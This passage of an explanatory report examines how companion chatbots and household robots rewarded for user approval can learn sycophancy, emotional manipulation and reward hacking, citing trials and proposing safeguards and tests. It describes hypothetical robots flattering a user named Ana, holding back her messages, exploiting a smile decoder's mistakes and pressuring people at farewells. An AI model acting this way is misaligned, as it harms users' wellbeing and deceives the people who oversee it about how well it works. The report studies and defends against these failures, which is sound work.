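| How engaging it was, first conversation | 11 points higher |
| How engaging it was, twentieth conversation | 4 points higher |
| How helpful it was, over the month | No significant difference |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | 6 points higher |
| Emotional and social health after a month | No significant difference |

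A trial that ended after one conversation would have greatly overestimated the appeal of the friendlier versions. Most participants did not become dependent, but 23% grew sadder about conversations ending while liking the chatbot less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that relationship-seeking chatbots would produce one extra person with this pattern for every 23 people who used them. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret about that.

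Other studies disagree about whether companion chatbots do more good or harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) cites users who say a companion eased their loneliness or helped with suicidal thoughts, but also research linking companion use to lower wellbeing. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites evidence of a subgroup whose dependence grows over time. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, described having a panic attack when the site was unavailable. Links between companion use and poor wellbeing don't show which causes the other, since lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot. Kirk's randomised trial avoids that problem, but it studied the general population over only one month.

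### How much of this applies to robots?

These studies used chatbots, so their results apply most directly to robots that talk. A robot that runs on a sycophantic language model will probably flatter people before it has learned anything from its household. Getting to know them could make the robot more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found that one model, Llama 4 Scout, agreed with users 25% more when it had access to their earlier conversations. A short summary of the user made no significant difference to that model, so a robot might be able to remember useful facts about Ana without flattering her more.

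Memory also has benefits. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites a two-month study in which children found companion robots more engaging if the robots remembered them. But the companion apps show that a system can be engaging without being helpful.

Williams's results apply less directly to the robots that researchers have trained so far. Tega had only a few emotional responses, so it could not lie about a booking. It also had only a few sessions with each child, whereas the chatbot learned from thousands of simulated conversations. The danger grows as robots can do more, remember more and learn from data from many homes. A robot that handles Ana's messages, for example, could mislead her in more ways than Tega could.

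A physical robot could also put more pressure on people than a chatbot could. One of the farewells in De Freitas's experiment described the chatbot grabbing the user by the arm, but only in text, whereas a robot could actually stand in the doorway. However, people might object to this sooner than to a subtle message, and Ana can move to another room or switch the robot off.

### Remedies and their limits

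The most direct safeguard is to measure outcomes that the robot was never rewarded for. Ana's family could check whether she paid her bills on time and how often she saw friends, and a month after the robot had left, they could ask her what she thought of it. The designer has to keep these measures out of the reward. A robot rewarded for the number of visits, for example, could invite people Ana doesn't want to see.

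OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when it collected and used feedback. This should reduce the reward for pleasing users briefly, but it also gives a system more to gain from changing what people want. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as long-term planning methods improve. They couldn't test this because their attempts to train over as many as ten steps were too unstable. The error Hibbard admitted also concerned long-term satisfaction, so a longer time horizon doesn't solve the problem by itself.

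A drift penalty like the one for chatbots would strongly discourage the robot from holding back messages if it almost never did so at first. It would do less to stop the robot from taking Ana's side, since any friendly robot does that sometimes. Even with such a penalty, people rated Jaques and colleagues' chatbots lower than the original model.

A robot could also remain uncertain about what its reward means. Suppose two interpretations fit all its training examples. Under the first, only a living person's smile counts, and under the second, anything that looks like a smile does. A framed photograph of Ana smiling would then earn a reward only under the second. If the robot uses the lower of the two reward estimates, it gains nothing by staring at the photograph. It could also ask Ana what she wants, though too many questions would annoy her.

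*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes a related solution, in which the machine calculates its reward from its model of the world instead of directly from what it observes. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), compares this to watching a film, where viewers know the events are made up and so don't update their beliefs about the real world. Similarly, a robot that knew it was looking at a photograph would not count it as a happy person. This could prevent the decoder from being fooled, but it wouldn't help if Ana were really smiling because the robot had flattered her. Uncertainty wouldn't help either if every interpretation the robot considered treated her pleasure as a sign of success.

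Explicit correction gives the robot more information than a smile does. Ana could say, "I wanted you to check the sums, not tell me I'm good at them." *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) studied reactions to robots' mistakes outside the laboratory and found that people volunteered additional information about 58% of the errors. But in 46% of interactions with repeated errors, people disengaged, for example by looking at their phones or walking away. Ana also can't correct a deception she hasn't discovered, and she may not want to correct flattery.

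Combining several rewards can help if the weights are right. Suppose a designer could measure the benefit in the earlier table, multiplied it by a weight w and added the result to the number of smiles. Helping with the bills would earn 12 + 8w and holding back messages 45 − 7w, so helping would earn more only if w were above 2.2. At w = 3, helping would earn 36 and holding back messages 24, so the robot would help. If the designer then doubled the weight on smiles, the totals would be 48 and 69, and the robot would hold back messages again. OpenAI describes a similar problem, in which new reward signals weakened one that had been keeping flattery under control.

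In practice, no sensor measures how much a robot benefits a person. A designer might add the number of bills paid to the robot's reward, but the combined reward would protect only the outcomes it includes, so the robot could help with the bills and still hold back messages.

### How to test for it

Several of these studies suggest checks that a designer could combine in one test. Before starting, the designer should stop the robot from learning and choose outcomes to measure that played no part in its reward. A well-designed robot that doesn't learn should take the same test for comparison.

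The designer can then stop the robot's learning and hide Ana's face from it, leaving the rest of the room visible. If learning continued, the missing reward would erase good habits as well as bad ones. A robot that has learned to help should still clear the table. If it leaves the dishes and keeps moving around to see her face, it has learned to pursue the smile. A robot with an ISR model also needs a longer test in which it keeps learning, in case the model is undertrained.

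Next, the designer should score recordings of the same evenings with a second decoder, trained on different people or using voices instead of faces. If the original decoder finds 20 signs of approval and the new one finds 2, the robot has probably learned to exploit the original one's mistakes. Human observers should check a sample too, since two decoders can share a weakness. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) studied the limits of detecting a robot's misunderstandings from users' faces and questioned whether people show such reactions to robots as they do to other people. Tega would have been a good candidate for this test, because its reward included the same valence that improved in the trial. A second decoder can't detect flattery, however, because Ana's pleasure at being flattered is real.

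The robot should also meet new people. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration Task* (2016) found that people differed noticeably in how expressive they were, and that some reactions didn't match whether the robot had acted correctly. A robot that does well only with expressive people may be neglecting quieter ones. New people can also reveal whether the robot has changed Ana, because it has had no time to change them. If she is delighted with it but visitors who see how it treats her are uneasy, the designer should find out why. Their unease doesn't prove that the robot has harmed her, since they may not share her taste in jokes.

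Finally, the designer should examine the most susceptible users separately. Suppose a robot improves the lives of 980 people by 1 point each and harms 20 people by 10 points each. The average gain is 0.78 points, which looks like a success. If 2% of people are susceptible, as in this example, a trial of 18 people has about a 70% chance (0.98¹⁸) of including none of them. A trial needs 149 people to have a 95% chance of including even one, and one person is too few to reveal a pattern.

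It is therefore better to recruit people who may be at higher risk, such as those who are lonely or already depend heavily on a companion, and report their results separately. But an experiment likely to harm them would be unethical. Designers can start with simulated users, as Williams and colleagues did, then run short, closely supervised trials with volunteers. Someone outside the project should be able to stop a trial, and should not treat smiles or time spent with the robot as evidence that continuing is safe.
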